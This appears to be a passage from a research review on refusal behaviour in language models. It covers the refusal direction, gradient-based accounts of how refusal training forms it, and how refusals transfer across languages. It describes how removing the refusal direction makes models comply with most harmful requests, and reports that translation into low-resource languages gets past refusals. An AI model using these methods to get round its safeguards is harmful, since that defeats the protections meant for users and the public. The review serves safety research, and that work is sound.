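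### The refusal direction

Later work has studied jailbreaks through the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's activations over harmful prompts, at one layer and token position, and subtract the average over harmless prompts:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They compute this for many layers and positions and keep the vector r whose removal reduces refusals most. Removing r means subtracting each activation's component along it. The model then complies with most harmful requests, and adding r instead makes it refuse more.

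*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) derives how a refusal direction could arise from gradients. A small training step on a refusal's first token changes the prompt's activation by about −η J Jᵀ g, where J is the table of the activation's gradients and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. This is the one-step formula with activations in place of logits. If every refusal starts with the same token, every g contains the same term, so the changes tend to point the same way. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average change partly aligned with the refusal direction.

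The number of directions depends on how varied the refusals are. Labunets measures this number by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the table of first-token targets, stable rank equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals open alike and 10 if ten openings are equally common. Models trained on more varied openings were harder to jailbreak by removing a single direction. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that repeated refusals concentrate the gradients. However, the derivation concerns each training prompt's effect on itself and does not predict refusals on other prompts.

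In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that activations from jailbreak prompts have a lower cosine similarity to the refusal direction than those from plain harmful requests, which fits the results from the artificial language. They then fine-tuned models to refuse while randomly removing the refusal direction at some layers and token positions. Across four model families, this cut the success rate of six kinds of attack by about 95%, and it also helped against attacks not included in training. The removal may have made the training activations more like those of jailbreaks, which would have raised the coupling between them. But the method also trained models to refuse partway through an answer, which may account for some of the gain.

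### Small changes of wording

Li and colleagues, whose activation distance predicted which groups of prompts emergent misalignment would affect, also tested it on prompt changes that keep the meaning and aren't attacks. They took eight standard questions and made 200 versions by adding random tokens at the end, then made 100 paraphrases of each question. For every version with added tokens, they sampled 30 answers from a fine-tuned model, and GPT-5.4-mini rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100. Ratings for the same question spanned 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model.

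The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of three predictors and these ratings. A useful distance would have a strongly negative correlation, and a useful direction would have a strongly positive one.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
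| | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance was nearly useless here. The misalignment direction, which the researchers computed from the fine-tuned model's answers and activations, worked well in one case and poorly in most others. The fitted direction was the most consistent. To obtain it, they took the starting model's activation x on each of the 822 prompts from their main experiment, subtracted the average activation μ of the training data, and chose the vector v that minimizes

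the average of (v · (x − μ) − y)² + a penalty on the length of v

Here y is the harmfulness rating of the *fine-tuned* model's answer. The activations come from before training, but the ratings exist only after it, so the direction, like the regression by Zhang and colleagues, is not a forecast. The correlations are again for bin averages, not single prompts.

A kernel forecast might predict refusals on such prompts better than distance does, because it also supplies a direction. If a fine-tune trains only the last layer, the predicted change in a prompt's refusal margin is the dot product of its activation and a fixed vector, which is the sum of the training activations weighted by their residuals. A developer can estimate that vector before training. The dot product counts only deviations that affect the margin, unlike distance from the average, which counts all deviations equally. Li and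 colleagues did not compute a direction from gradients, and their experiment concerns harmful fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether such a direction would predict refusals on paraphrases.

### Refusal training in one language

In an early gradient measurement across languages, Grosse and colleagues (2023) used influence functions to estimate how strongly English training texts influenced models' responses to a few prompts and their Korean and Turkish translations. The influence hardly carried over to the translations in the smallest model, which had 810 million parameters, but it carried over more in larger models. The estimates were for pretraining data, and the researchers did not check them by retraining.

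*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. The review lists uneven pretraining coverage and a lack of preference data in the languages themselves among the causes.

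Developers rarely disclose which languages their safety data covered, so comparing finished models does not isolate the effect of training in one language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) controls the training languages. It starts from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction others had already removed, and trains them with DPO on harmful prompts in 12 European languages or a subset of them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this training. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

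| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The effect of training on English alone spread very widely to other languages. The paper's conclusion that English is not enough rests on the larger model, where 19.8% of Slovenian and 13.5% of Slovak requests still succeeded. In the smaller model, English alone gave a lower overall success rate than all twelve languages together (2.5% against 3.5%). Both models had been through Meta's safety training before the removal. The new fine-tune may have restored a mechanism that already worked across languages, so the results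 probably overstate how far a first round of English refusals would spread.

The same work includes eleven runs that each train the smaller model on one language. Training on Latvian or Lithuanian left the other languages most exposed, and training on other languages tended to leave Latvian and Lithuanian most exposed. A symmetric kernel predicts this pattern because weak coupling between languages limits transfer in both directions. A simpler explanation, that the model knows Latvian and Lithuanian less well, also predicts it.

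### Why similar directions need not mean transfer

Refusals might transfer to every language if the refusal direction were the same in all of them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to test whether the direction is the same. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in all 13. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language.

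Yet the unmodified models refused far less often in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model often separating harmful and harmless prompts poorly outside English, even though the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. If harmless prompts sit at 0, harmful English prompts at 10 and harmful Korean prompts at 4, the model refuses only the English ones. The harmless-to-harmful difference vectors for the two languages still have a cosine similarity of 1, because cosine similarity ignores length.

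*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after Ivanova removed the refusal direction computed from each language.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
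| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high compliance figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model complied with most of them before any direction was removed. Ivanova therefore divides each rise in compliance by the largest rise possible. By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the model's original refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction eliminated almost none in either language, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often.

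In this experiment, the English and Bashkir refusal directions were almost at right angles at layer 30, where both were extracted (cosine similarity −0.01). Yet the English direction accounted for most of the model's refusals in Bashkir. The model refuses so few Bashkir requests that the Bashkir direction, a difference between average activations, probably reflects other things, such as topic. The two directions were most similar at layers 35 to 40, so a developer who compared them only at layer 30 would have missed the connection.

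Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured both angle and length. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using literal translations of harmful prompts and versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. For each language they computed the retained component:

retained component = (r(English) · r(language)) / (r(English) · r(English))

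The projection of each language's vector onto the English one, as a share of the English vector's length, equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths. It was below 10% in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27% for literal prompts and 28% for adapted ones. The cosine similarity for Swahili in Llama was 0.46, so the Swahili vector was about 0.6 times as long as the English one. The length ratio for Twi in Qwen2.5 was also about 0.6, but the cosine similarity was only 0.14. Most of the loss therefore came from the angle between the vectors, which conflicts with the account of parallel directions and poor separation.

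The choice of prompts may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse before computing each direction, and Oppong and colleagues apparently did not. A direction computed from requests the model already refuses is more likely to match the English one. Most of the languages in the earlier work also have much more text available than Twi or Hausa.

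Geometry also predicted behaviour poorly in these African languages. Averaged over the three models, Hausa retained almost none of the English direction and Swahili about 6%, but the average probability of a standard refusal was 3.6% on literal Hausa prompts and 0.2% on literal Swahili prompts. The ranking of the languages is uncertain because both probabilities are very low and a fixed list of refusal phrases can miss refusals in unexpected wording or another language. Literal prompts and versions adapted to local culture gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95.

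### What the kernel account predicts across languages

No forecast of refusals on jailbreak or translated prompts from gradients or the eNTK has turned up in the literature. The nearest thing is a derivation in an appendix to Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*. Let g(E) and g(N) be the gradients of the refusal error in English and in another language, and let α be the weight of that language's own examples in the training data. One training step with learning rate η changes the other language's error by about

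−η (g(N) · g(E) + α ‖g(N)‖²)

The first term is the transfer from English. The second comes from training in the language itself and, to first order, always lowers the error. Without examples in that language, α is zero and the change in error depends entirely on the overlap.

Miao and colleagues apply the formula to what they call shared safety pathways, which are linked neurons in neighbouring layers that respond to harmful requests in both languages. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages on harmless prompts raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B from 31% to 53% on one benchmark. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the pathways matter for refusals in the finished model.

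The researchers recorded how differently each shared neuron responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and found that these patterns were more similar between English and the other languages than in random sets of neurons. They did not measure gradient overlap, which also depends on the error signals coming back from the output. Those signals may differ if the model refuses in another language. For example, raising the probability of "I" as the first word does little for a refusal that opens in Swahili. A forecast for translated prompts would therefore need to specify the language of both the request and the refusal.

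Their training results fit the formula in outline. For Gemma 2 9B, training the pathways on English alone lowered the average success rate of harmful requests from 12.3% to 3.9% on MultiJail, a set of translated harmful prompts, and adding the other languages lowered it to 2.3%. In a further test, they left one language at a time out of the training data:

| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
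|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Afrikaans | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hungarian | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Nepali | 13.7 | 2.9 |

Miao and colleagues suggest that Nepali, which has little pretraining text, may depend more on its own examples because its patterns align less well with English. Yet without any Nepali examples, the success rate still fell by 79%, about as much as for Korean and far more than for Bengali. Transfer between related languages can't easily explain the difference between Nepali and Bengali. The two are related, but under a symmetric kernel, training on either language would affect the other about equally if the training updates were similar.

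The effect of model size is also hard to reconcile with a simple kernel account. If larger models couple languages more strongly, as Grosse and colleagues' estimates suggest, English refusals should spread further in them. Results for Meta's own chat models fit this prediction. In the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 18.5% of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version and 4.4% against the 70-billion one. But after the controlled English-only training, the larger model was more vulnerable, at 9.1% compared with 3.3% for the smaller one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of coupling, because the two starting models may have lost different amounts of their earlier safety training, and Meta may have trained on more languages than English.

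Coupling also cannot explain why some models refuse translations more often than the originals, as Llama-3.3-70B did in Neuwinger and colleagues' work. If English training spreads only partially to a translation, it should increase refusal less on the translation than on the original. The model may already have been more likely to refuse the translations before safety training, or its developers may have trained on other languages directly. A kernel forecast can include the starting margins, but it needs the actual training data to account for any direct training on other languages.
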